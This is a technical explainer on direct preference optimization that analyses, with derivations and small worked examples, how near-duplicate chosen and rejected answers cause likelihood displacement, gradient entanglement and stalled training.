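# Near-duplicate rejected answers and training instability in direct preference optimization

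## How DPO learns from a pair, and what counts as a near-duplicate

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A person or an automatic judge has rated the chosen answer better. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers still use DPO routinely. For example, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage with more than 100,000 pairs.

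Training can go wrong when the two answers are nearly the same. Researchers have seen the probability of the chosen answer fall along with that of the rejected one, sometimes while unwanted answers become more likely. Yet a rejected answer that is only slightly wrong isolates the mistake the model should stop making, so some people look for such pairs. Whether near-duplicates cause damage depends a good deal on how "near-duplicate" and "damage" are defined, and papers use both terms loosely.

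### The loss and its gradient

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_k$ for the $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before it and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which is the answer's log-probability. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139. Adding 1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

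DPO measures change against a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began. This is normally a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, that is, training on example answers. The reference model comes from RLHF, where the goal is high reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number $\beta$, for drifting away from it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem:

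$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ starts from each answer's old log-probability and adds an amount that grows with its reward $r$. The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is hopelessly expensive to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, puts the chance that a judge prefers one answer at $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, this leaves a loss for each pair that needs no reward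 model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right]$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. Each logarithm inside the bracket is a log-ratio, which measures how much log-probability the answer has gained or lost since training began.

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper and the setting in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, so it has become about seven times as probable, and the rejected answer has −3, so it has shrunk to a twentieth. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Write $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities that the current model gives the chosen and the rejected answer. The gradient, which fixes the direction and size of the next update,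 is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \nabla_\theta \ell^+ - \nabla_\theta \ell^- \right]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the second pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights both terms, and here it equals $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. It shrinks towards zero as the margin grows and rises above one half when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

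At the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is exactly 0.5. These values are the same whether the pair is a good essay and gibberish or two essays that differ by a comma, so the weight does not shrink the update from a near-duplicate pair. At this step, the similarity between the two answers can affect the update only through the bracket, which subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's.

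The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount. If they are −4 and −9 instead of +2 and −3, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss still 0.474, although the chosen answer is now about 55 times less probable than at the start. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a run on the small open model Pythia-410M, using a set of human preferences from Anthropic, in which the chosen answers lost 11.90 in log-probability and the rejected ones 26.35. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single pair with those changes would have a margin of about 1.45 and a low loss of about 0.21, even though the chosen answer would have become roughly 150,000 times less probable. Over a long answer, the fall per token could still be slight.

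### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure of how similar two answers are is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by length makes long and short answers comparable. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), Pal and colleagues designed a method called Smaug after observing that DPO could lose accuracy on pairs with small edit distances.

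A second measure is the gap between the log-probabilities that one model gives the two answers. This gap differs from the margin. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), DPO's own loss uses the margin, while an added penalty applies only when the current model still gives the rejected answer the higher likelihood. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −90, the likelihood gap is 50 and the margin at the start of training is 0. Two answers with nothing in common can also have equal likelihoods, so a small gap is weak evidence that their content is similar.

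The third looks inside the model. Before each token, the network computes a vector called a hidden embedding, from which it then derives the next-token probabilities. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, add up these vectors over all positions of each answer. Writing $H^+$ for the chosen answer's sum and $H^-$ for the rejected answer's, their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

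$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score counts as more similar. The score has a peculiarity that the word "similarity" hides, though. Two identical answers score exactly 0, and a rejected answer whose vectors point the same way but add up to something longer scores above 0. Length therefore leaks in. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had the longer answer on the rejected side, and when they filtered data they switched to a version normalized for length. The score also belongs to a particular model, so a pair can be close for one network and less close for another.

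The fourth measure is the reward gap, or how much higher a judge rates the chosen answer than the rejected one. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult when this gap is small. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from GPT-4, the gap is less than 1.0 for about half the pairs, and 7,387 fall under the stricter cutoff of 0.5. The "margin" in the paper's title is this difference in ratings, which exists before any training and is unrelated to $m$.

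These measures can disagree badly. Consider "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day", where the first is correct. They are near-duplicates in wording because they differ by one edit, but a competent judge should give them very different rewards. Conversely, two polite refusals of the same request can share almost no phrases and be equally good. "Hard negative", the usual term for a rejected answer that is difficult to distinguish from a good one, fits either pair depending on who or what is comparing the answers.

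### Where near-duplicate pairs come from

Many near-duplicate pairs arise unintentionally. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model and then collects a preference between them, and two samples from one model tend to be similar. The *Index SLM Technical Report* shows that this practice is still used. For writing tasks, the developers sample answers from the model, score them with an in-house reward model and build pairs from the scores. The problem is acute in safety training because a model that already refuses most harmful requests will often refuse in both answers. When Razin and colleagues built pairs this way from two moderately safe models, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

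Editing produces near-duplicates by design. When a translator corrects a machine translation, the corrected text becomes the chosen answer and the machine's draft the rejected one. Code can be edited into pairs in the same way. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) examined five open preference datasets, including Code-Preference-Pairs, which holds over 55,000 pairs. The rejected side of each pair is a program with bugs deliberately inserted, while the chosen side works and has explanatory comments. The dataset was an outlier when the researchers plotted reward against prompt difficulty, which they traced to pairs where the code was the same on both sides and only the inline comments differed. Such a pair can teach a model only about commenting, whatever the dataset was meant to teach. Its two sides are close in reward, but extensive comments can make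 the edit distance quite large.

The other datasets contain less visible near-ties. Djuhera and colleagues scored every answer with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. In HelpSteer, a smaller set with human ratings, the reward gaps clustered around zero. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both answers the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. So a small reward gap often comes with a doubtful label, and when a study finds harm from small-gap pairs, the harm may come from wrong labels.

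In one test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different selections of pairs from HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, and averaged its benchmark scores. Keeping only pairs with a reward gap above the 60th percentile lowered the average from 51.53 to 50.45. Keeping every pair in which the reward model agreed with the label raised it to 52.25. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. The first filter discards about 60% of the data, which could explain some of the drop, but the result is still evidence against treating a small reward gap as a defect in itself.

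The dataset of doctored programs did not ruin the models trained on it either. It gave the best results of the five on HumanEval, a test of code writing, raising the Llama model's score from 57.9% to 70.7%. The same model fell from 55.0% to 45.1% on a set of science questions, but Qwen's score there held steady, and training only on code would explain the drop as well as near-duplication would. Benchmark scores don't show whether the chosen answers lost probability during training.

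The study's theoretical appendix is less convincing. According to the appendix, near-tied pairs produce small margins, and therefore weak and conflicting gradients. But the margin in DPO measures how far the model has moved, so it is zero for every pair at the first step. A smaller margin also gives a pair more weight in the gradient. If near-ties do produce conflicting gradients, the cause must be the labels or the bracketed term.

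### Falling probability, collapse and stalled training

"Instability" covers at least three outcomes. The first is what Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers' average log-probability ends lower than it began even though the loss has gone down. They consider this benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. In their simplest catastrophic case, training a model to favour "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

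Whether a model collapses depends on which outputs gain probability. In the Pythia run above, the log-probability of the most likely output rose by 5.85, while those of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. In the worst case, a model produces a narrow range of outputs or nonsense, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) lists noisy preference data among the causes. The often-reproduced summaries from Rafailov and colleagues that degenerate into repeating the word "when" come from a cruder baseline, which pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down without DPO's weight. They illustrate the failure that the weight guards against, so they aren't evidence that DPO itself fails this way.

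Training can also become erratic, with the loss or gradient jumping about, or it can stall. Pang and colleagues observed stalling when they split UltraFeedback into three bands by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO. On the small-gap band, the loss fell more slowly, the model ordered fewer pairs correctly and the margins stayed small. Some of this would be expected from uncertain labels under any method. They suggest unstable gradients as a possible reason, but these results show slow progress rather than erratic progress.

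A stalled run has small margins, but a displaced run can have very large ones. Pang and colleagues still connect stalling with displacement, writing that hard-to-distinguish pairs often induce likelihood displacement and citing Razin and colleagues among others. However, the pairs that Razin and colleagues identified were close in hidden embeddings, while Pang's were close in ratings, and a result about one kind of closeness does not necessarily apply to the other.

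## Theory: how one training step moves two similar answers

The difference between the two answers' gradients distinguishes a near-duplicate pair from other pairs at the first step of DPO. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived the effect of this difference on each answer separately.

### One step on one pair

The gradient of an answer's log-probability has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Write $g^+$ for the chosen answer's gradient and $g^-$ for the rejected answer's. With a step of size $\eta$, gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

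$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

If the step is small, the change in any answer's log-probability is approximately the inner product of that answer's gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores how the gradients themselves change along the way. Applying it to each answer gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\left(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right)$$

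$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \lVert g^- \rVert^2\right)$$

The squared-norm terms have the expected effects of raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. The inner product appears because the same parameters produce both answers. When the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's, and raising the chosen answer's probability also raises the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

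Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap between the two log-probabilities widens by $C\lVert g^+ - g^- \rVert^2$, and the margin grows by $\beta$ times that. A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never makes the pair's loss worse. Where the two answers end up individually is another matter. There are three possibilities, shown here with changes in units of $C$:

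| Size of the inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Example: $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$, $\lVert g^- \rVert^2$, $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ | Changes (chosen, rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls | 4, 9, 3 | +1, −6 |
| Between them, with $g^-$ longer | Falls | Falls further | 4, 9, 5 | −1, −4 |
| Between them, with $g^+$ longer | Rises further | Rises | 9, 4, 5 | +4, +1 |

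In the middle row, the chosen answer changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The gap grows by 3, so the step lowers the DPO loss even though both answers become less likely. At this order of approximation, the chosen answer can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely. That would require an inner product larger than both squared norms, and an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms.

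Equivalently, the chosen answer becomes less likely when the cosine between the gradients, which measures how closely they align regardless of their length, exceeds $\lVert g^+ \rVert / \lVert g^- \rVert$. In the middle row the cosine is 5/6 and the ratio of lengths is 2/3. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the rejected answer's gradient must be the longer of the two, however similar they are. Yuan and colleagues report that it often was longer. In their training runs on the same set of human preferences between summaries, both answers became less likely under Llama-3 8B but tended to become more likely under Mistral 7B, especially towards the end.

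Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, reach the same formulas by treating training as a continuous flow instead of a series of steps. They then ask how much room there is for the good outcome, in which the chosen answer holds steady or rises while the rejected one falls. For DPO and a positive cosine $\rho$, their condition reduces to

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\lVert g^+ \rVert}{\lVert g^- \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}$$

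At a cosine of 0.5, one gradient can be up to twice as long as the other, but at 0.99 their lengths must agree to within about 1%. The permitted range of the length ratio has width $2\lvert\log\rho\rvert$ on a logarithmic scale, which goes to zero as the gradients align. In the fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues measured, the cosines were typically positive but stayed below 1, so the range never shrank to zero.

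### What changes as the two answers converge

A narrow range doesn't by itself imply trouble for near-duplicates. As two answers become more similar, their gradients usually do too, in both length and direction, which moves the pair towards the middle of the range even as the range narrows. The calculation below takes the limit to find which effect is stronger. It follows from Yuan and colleagues' formulas but is not one of their theorems.

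Write the rejected gradient as $g^- = g^+ + e$, where $e$ is the small difference that the edit makes. Here "near-duplicate" means close in gradient, which similar wording makes likely but doesn't guarantee. In units of $C$, the changes become

$$\text{chosen: } -\langle g^+, e \rangle \qquad \text{rejected: } -\langle g^+, e \rangle - \lVert e \rVert^2 \qquad \text{gap: } \lVert e \rVert^2$$

Both answers shift by $-\langle g^+, e \rangle$, and the rejected one falls by an additional $\lVert e \rVert^2$. Only this additional fall widens the gap between them and so lowers the DPO loss. If $e$ shrinks without changing direction, the shared shift shrinks in proportion to $\lVert e \rVert$ and the additional fall in proportion to $\lVert e \rVert^2$. The shared shift per unit of added gap therefore grows as $1/\lVert e \rVert$.

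Suppose $\lVert g^+ \rVert = 10$ and the cosine between $g^+$ and $e$ is 0.5. With $\lVert e \rVert = 1$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 while the gap widens by 1, a ratio of 5. With $\lVert e \rVert = 0.1$, it falls by 0.5 while the gap widens by 0.01, a ratio of 50. When $\lVert e \rVert = 1$, the ratio of gradient lengths is 0.949 and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.997, so the pair lies outside the range for the good outcome even though the gradients are nearly equal in length.

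In a single step, however, the closer pair lowers the chosen answer's likelihood by only a tenth as much. It is worse only relative to the margin it gains, so the total harm depends on how long training continues. A short run may leave the pair with almost no margin and the chosen answer only slightly less likely. In a long run, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays near one half while the margin is near zero, so the pair keeps producing the same lopsided updates as the weights on better-separated pairs shrink.

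The result also depends on the direction of $e$. If its cosine with $g^+$ is negative, the common movement is upward, and the chosen answer gains probability, usually along with the rejected one. If $e$ is perpendicular to $g^+$, there is no common movement, and the pair behaves well however close its answers are. In a network with billions of parameters, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 is a substantial assumption. It means that the edit changes the gradient partly along the direction that controls the probability of the whole answer. That seems plausible for an edit that makes many later words a little less predictable, but it doesn't follow from the algebra.

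The chosen answer rises while the rejected one falls only if the cosine between $g^+$ and $e$ lies between $-\lVert e \rVert / \lVert g^+ \rVert$ and 0. With the numbers above, that range is −0.1 to 0 for the first pair and −0.01 to 0 for the second. The two answers in a near-duplicate pair therefore both rise or both fall unless the edit's gradient is almost perpendicular to the chosen answer's gradient.

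If the two answers are exact duplicates, then $e = 0$, the gradients cancel, and the pair produces no update. Such pairs waste computation but are harmless, so a filter that removes only exact duplicates would keep any pairs that could destabilize training.

### Identical words before and after the first difference

The gradient of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and each token's gradient depends on everything before it. In the earlier pair, "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day", we treat each word or number as one token. Both answers begin with "Take" after the same prompt, so this token contributes the same gradient to $g^+$ and $g^-$ and drops out when DPO subtracts one from the other. The words "mg twice a day" are also the same, but they follow "5" in one answer and "50" in the other, so the network computes different hidden embeddings for them and,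 in general, different gradients. These gradients may nearly cancel, but some remainder is left.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *TAB-PO* for models that extract structured records from text. Two records in their preference pairs may differ by one label and share nearly all their brackets, field names and quotation marks. The contributions of tokens before the first difference cancel. After it, even identical punctuation can contribute, so part of the DPO update may come from tokens that don't affect whether the record is correct. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. In their two datasets, the tokens that determine correctness made up an average of about 20.0% and 13.4% of each record.

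Those percentages count tokens; they don't measure how much gradient each token contributes. A closing bracket that the model predicts with near certainty in both records has a tiny gradient in each, and the difference between the two gradients is even smaller. The researchers' gradient measurements are better evidence for dilution than the counts. They show that DPO variants working on whole answers could put substantial weight on formatting and other non-critical tokens.

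It would be easy to conclude from the cancellation that a shared opening is safe. It receives no direct push, but the update from the rest of the answer can still change its probability. Write $a$ for the summed gradient of the shared opening and $b^+$ and $b^-$ for the gradients of the two endings. Then $g^+ = a + b^+$ and $g^- = a + b^-$, and the chosen answer changes by

$$C\,\langle a + b^+,\; b^+ - b^- \rangle$$

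The shared opening cancels out of the update, on the right of the inner product, but remains on the left because its tokens still count towards the answer's log-probability. In a model with just two parameters, if $b^+ = (1, 1)$ and $b^- = (1.5, -1)$, the update points along $(-0.5, 2)$. With no shared opening, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 1.5 and the rejected one's falls by 2.75, in units of $C$. If both answers share an opening with gradient $a = (10, 0)$, the update is unchanged and the gap still widens by 4.25, but the opening's log-probability falls by 5. The chosen answer's total therefore falls by 3.5 and the rejected one's by 7.75.

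Yuan and colleagues argue in an appendix that a long shared prefix can still break the condition for the good outcome. In the near-duplicate limit, a longer opening can increase $\lVert g^+ \rVert$ while leaving $e$ unchanged, which raises the side effect per unit of gap. A longer opening doesn't always have this effect, because an opening whose gradient is perpendicular to the update is unaffected to first order. Fodeh and colleagues add that if the model's prediction of a token in the shared opening was uncertain to begin with, DPO does not directly correct it.

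In their main theoretical result on shared tokens, Yuan and colleagues show that, for simplified models, the inner product of the two answers' gradients increases as the answers have more similar tokens. They also show that the inner product can be large and positive for the whole answers even when it is small or negative for individual tokens.

A small calculation makes the second result less surprising. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and its only parameters are the three scores that determine these probabilities. The chosen answer is the first token and the rejected answer is the second. Their gradients are $(0.6, -0.3, -0.3)$ and $(-0.4, 0.7, -0.3)$, with an inner product of −0.36. A DPO step changes the chosen token's log-probability by +0.90 and the rejected token's by −1.10, in units of $C$, as intended. But a token that both answers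 have in the same context contributes the inner product of its gradient with itself, which can't be negative. The tokens that differ can therefore move the two probabilities in the intended directions while the shared text around them produces the entanglement. A real network computes its scores from shared internal parameters, so even a pair of one-word answers may not behave this well.

Yuan and colleagues tested the token-level prediction on a sentiment task with GPT-2, a small early language model, and their measurements supported it. This led them to propose sparse preference optimization, which restricts the comparison to selected tokens. In one case, however, the chosen answer lost probability even though the measured gradients did not violate the condition for it to rise. The inner product is still a useful diagnostic, but something other than the first-order effect on the pair must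 have contributed to that fall.

### How far the parameters have to move

The calculations so far concern a single step. For a view of a whole run, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, replace the network with a simpler model that one can follow exactly. Their paper is mainly an experimental study of where rejected answers should come from, and the model serves to explain its results. Each answer has a fixed list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and training adjusts a single vector $v$, which starts at zero:

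$$\pi_v(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(v \cdot \phi(x,y)\right)}{Z_v(x)}$$

This model is log-linear because an answer's log-probability is linear in $v$, apart from the contribution of the normalizing denominator $Z_v(x)$. If the features are the network's initial gradients, the model matches the real network to first order at the start of training.

An answer's log-ratio is now $v \cdot \phi(x,y) - \log Z_v(x)$. As in the derivation of DPO, the denominator cancels in the margin, which leaves

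$$m = \beta\, v \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)$$

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so reaching a positive margin $m$ requires $\lVert v \rVert \ge m / (\beta \lVert \delta \rVert)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5, $v \cdot \delta$ must equal 5. The parameters must therefore move at least 5 if $\delta$ has length 1, and at least 50 if it has length 0.1. Gradient descent on one pair moves $v$ along $\delta$, which is the shortest route, but its steps also shrink in proportion to $\lVert \delta \rVert$. The pair with the shorter $\delta$ has ten times as far to go with steps a tenth as large, so it needs about a hundred times as many steps.

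A run on such pairs would look much like the stalled training Pang and colleagues observed, although their pairs had similar ratings but may not have had similar features.

Long movements also increase $\log Z_v(x)$, which is subtracted from every answer's log-ratio and so cancels out of the margin. Cai and colleagues prove that when the features are the initial gradients, they average to zero over the reference model's own answers. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, $\log Z_v(x)$ is therefore never negative. For small $v$, it is about half the variance of $v \cdot \phi$ across the reference model's answers, so moving ten times as far in the same direction makes it about a hundred times as large. A first-order calculation omits this term, which can bring the chosen answer down even when the gradients predict a rise. This is one possible explanation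 for the exception in the GPT-2 tests.

The log-linear model also explains the appeal of a rejected answer that is almost right. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct version computes `max(xs)`. One wrong version computes `min(xs)` and another computes `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number in the list is negative. For a list containing −3 and −1, the three programs return −1, −3 and 0.

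Two features describe each program, one for choosing the maximum over the minimum and one for the mistaken lower limit of zero. The correct program has features $(1, 0)$, `min(xs)` has $(-1, 0)$, and the program with the lower limit has $(1, 1)$. Subtracting each wrong program's features from the correct program's gives $(2, 0)$ for `min(xs)` and $(0, -1)$ for the program with the lower limit. In the second case the first feature cancels, so training corrects the lower limit without changing the choice of the maximum. This cancellation also makes a near-duplicate pair slow to gain margin.

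In this example, `min(xs)` is one word away from the correct program, but its feature difference is twice as long as that of the other wrong answer, which adds more text. The feature values are assigned by hand, and a trained network might represent the programs differently, but the example suggests that edit distance can be a poor stand-in for $\lVert \delta \rVert$.

### Batches, optimizers and longer runs

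The first-order formulas describe one pair and one small step of plain gradient descent. Actual training combines many pairs in each update, 32 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The chosen answer of one pair then moves according to the inner product of its gradient with the combined update. Unrelated pairs in the batch may undo the harm, but if one kind of edit produced the whole dataset, the differences $e$ may point in similar directions, so that the shared downward movements accumulate instead of averaging out.

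Most language-model training uses a variant of Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a closer pair does not necessarily do less damage per step. If a dataset consists entirely of near-duplicates, all the gradients are small, and Adam scales the steps back up to roughly their normal size. The probabilities of the chosen answers could then fall about as quickly as they would with better-separated pairs, while the margins grow more slowly. In a mixed dataset, the larger gradients from other pairs determine the scaling, and the near-duplicates have little effect.

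The gradients change over many steps, so one can't multiply the effect of the first step by the number of steps. The ratio of 50 in the earlier example doesn't mean that a chosen answer will lose 500 in log-probability by the time the gap reaches 10. Chen and colleagues so use their equations to predict only the direction of movement, not exact trajectories. The log-linear model avoids the problem by keeping the features fixed, but a real network's features shift as it learns, and the approximation becomes less reliable the further the parameters move. Near-duplicate pairs require the largest parameter change for a given margin, so the theory is least reliable for them late in training.

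## Theory: where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities over all possible answers add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) concludes that the probability shifts towards out-of-distribution responses (answers unlike the training data). The fixed sum alone implies only that the probability goes to answers outside the pair, so the shift may be harmless.

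Razin and colleagues study which answers gain probability by analysing the last step of the network's computation, where the formulas are short. Comparing each answer's gradient with the update could in principle identify these answers too, but it would explain less, because a gradient is a list of billions of numbers that are hard to relate to the answer's meaning.

### From hidden embeddings to probabilities

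The hidden embedding at each position, written $h$, depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the token unembedding $W_z$, which is the same in every context. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability:

$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp \langle W_z, h_x \rangle}{\sum_{z'} \exp \langle W_{z'}, h_x \rangle}$$

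Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities. For small logit changes, a token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average logit change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability.

Razin and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The first is gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps, so their theorems give rates of change at an instant. The second is that training can adjust each hidden embedding directly, as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes it from the layers below. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), by Mixon, Parshall and Pi, introduced this "unconstrained features model" to explain a geometric pattern in the last layer of trained classifiers. The usual justification, which *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) recounts, is that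 a very large network can produce arbitrary vectors at its last layer. This is a reasonable argument about where training can end up, but it is weaker support for a claim about a single step, because a real network can't move one hidden embedding without disturbing others.

### One-token answers

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with the invented unembeddings below, and the training pair has "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. The unembeddings are fixed, so only the hidden embedding $h$ can move. The gap between the two log-probabilities is $\langle h, W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$, which widens fastest when $h$ moves along $(1, 0) - (2, -1) = (-1, 1)$.

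| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Never | (2, −1) | 0.1 | −3 | −2.1 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | 0.1 | +2 | +2.9 |

The average change in logit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.9. Subtracting this average from each logit's change gives the last column. "No" loses probability even though it is the chosen answer, but "Never" loses more, so the DPO loss falls. "Yes" gains probability although it was in neither answer.

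The first coordinate behaves like strength of denial, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Moving from "Never" towards "No" reduces denial, and "Yes" lies further in the same direction.

The changes in log-probability are rates for a small step, but with fixed unembeddings $h$ always moves in the same direction, so we can also calculate the probabilities later in the run. Once $h$ has moved by the full $(-1, 1)$, the probabilities are about 28% for "No", 0.5% for "Never" and 71% for "Yes". At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only 0.2, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. The model has reversed its answer while most of the pair's loss remains.

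Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token answers also lets the unembeddings move. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens and $W^+$ and $W^-$ for their unembeddings. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi^+ = w \Big[ (1 - \pi^+) \lVert W^+ \rVert^2 + \pi^- \lVert W^- \rVert^2 - (1 - \pi^+ + \pi^-) \langle W^+, W^- \rangle - \sum_{z} \pi_z \langle W_z, W^+ - W^- \rangle + (1 - \pi^+ + \pi^-) \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big]$$

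where the sum runs over the tokens outside the pair. For DPO, the weight $w$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. It is always positive, so with a single pair, $\beta$ and the reference model affect the speed of the change at a given moment but not its sign.

In the example, the first four terms are 0.2, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to −0.1. The third term makes similarity harmful because, for unembeddings of fixed lengths, a larger inner product between the pair lowers the chosen token's probability more. If the two unembeddings were identical, however, the first four terms would cancel, much as the gradients of exact duplicates do.

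The fifth term comes from training the unembeddings and can't be negative. The example omits it because the unembeddings were frozen, but it would have made a large difference. The hidden embedding that produces probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is about (4.16, 6.24), whose squared length is 56, so the fifth term is about 16.9. If the hidden embedding and the unembeddings could both move freely, "No" would gain probability and "Yes" would lose it.

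But making every unembedding four times longer and the hidden embedding four times shorter leaves every probability unchanged, while multiplying the first four terms by 16 and dividing the fifth by 16. The total is then about −0.5, and the probability of "No" falls again. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that similar tokens always cause displacement. The outcome depends on the relative scale of the unembeddings and the hidden embedding and, in a real network, on how easily updates to the lower layers change $h$. Only experiments can settle that, and the next section covers Razin and colleagues' tests with single words.

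They also prove that the chosen token never loses probability in the opposite extreme, where the hidden embedding is fixed and the unembeddings are trainable, because only the fifth term remains. The three-token calculation in the previous section was a case of this with $\lVert h \rVert = 1$, and its result of +0.90 is 1 − 0.4 + 0.3. A one-token answer can thus lose probability only if its hidden embedding changes. Razin and colleagues cite this result against a rival account based on the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output during training moves probability to the output that was already most likely.

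For a token $z$ outside the pair, the rate is $w$ times $\langle W_z, W^+ - W^- \rangle$ plus a constant that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens whose unembeddings align best with the difference $W^+ - W^-$ therefore gain most in log-probability, and this difference may point in a very different direction from $W^+$. Razin and colleagues split the difference into a part along $W^+$ and a part perpendicular to it. For "No" preferred over "Never" in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the part along $W^+$ had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part had length 3.14. The perpendicular part was longer in all six combinations of model and pair they measured. They argue that because directions among unembeddings tend to encode meaning, probability can flow to tokens that are unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one.

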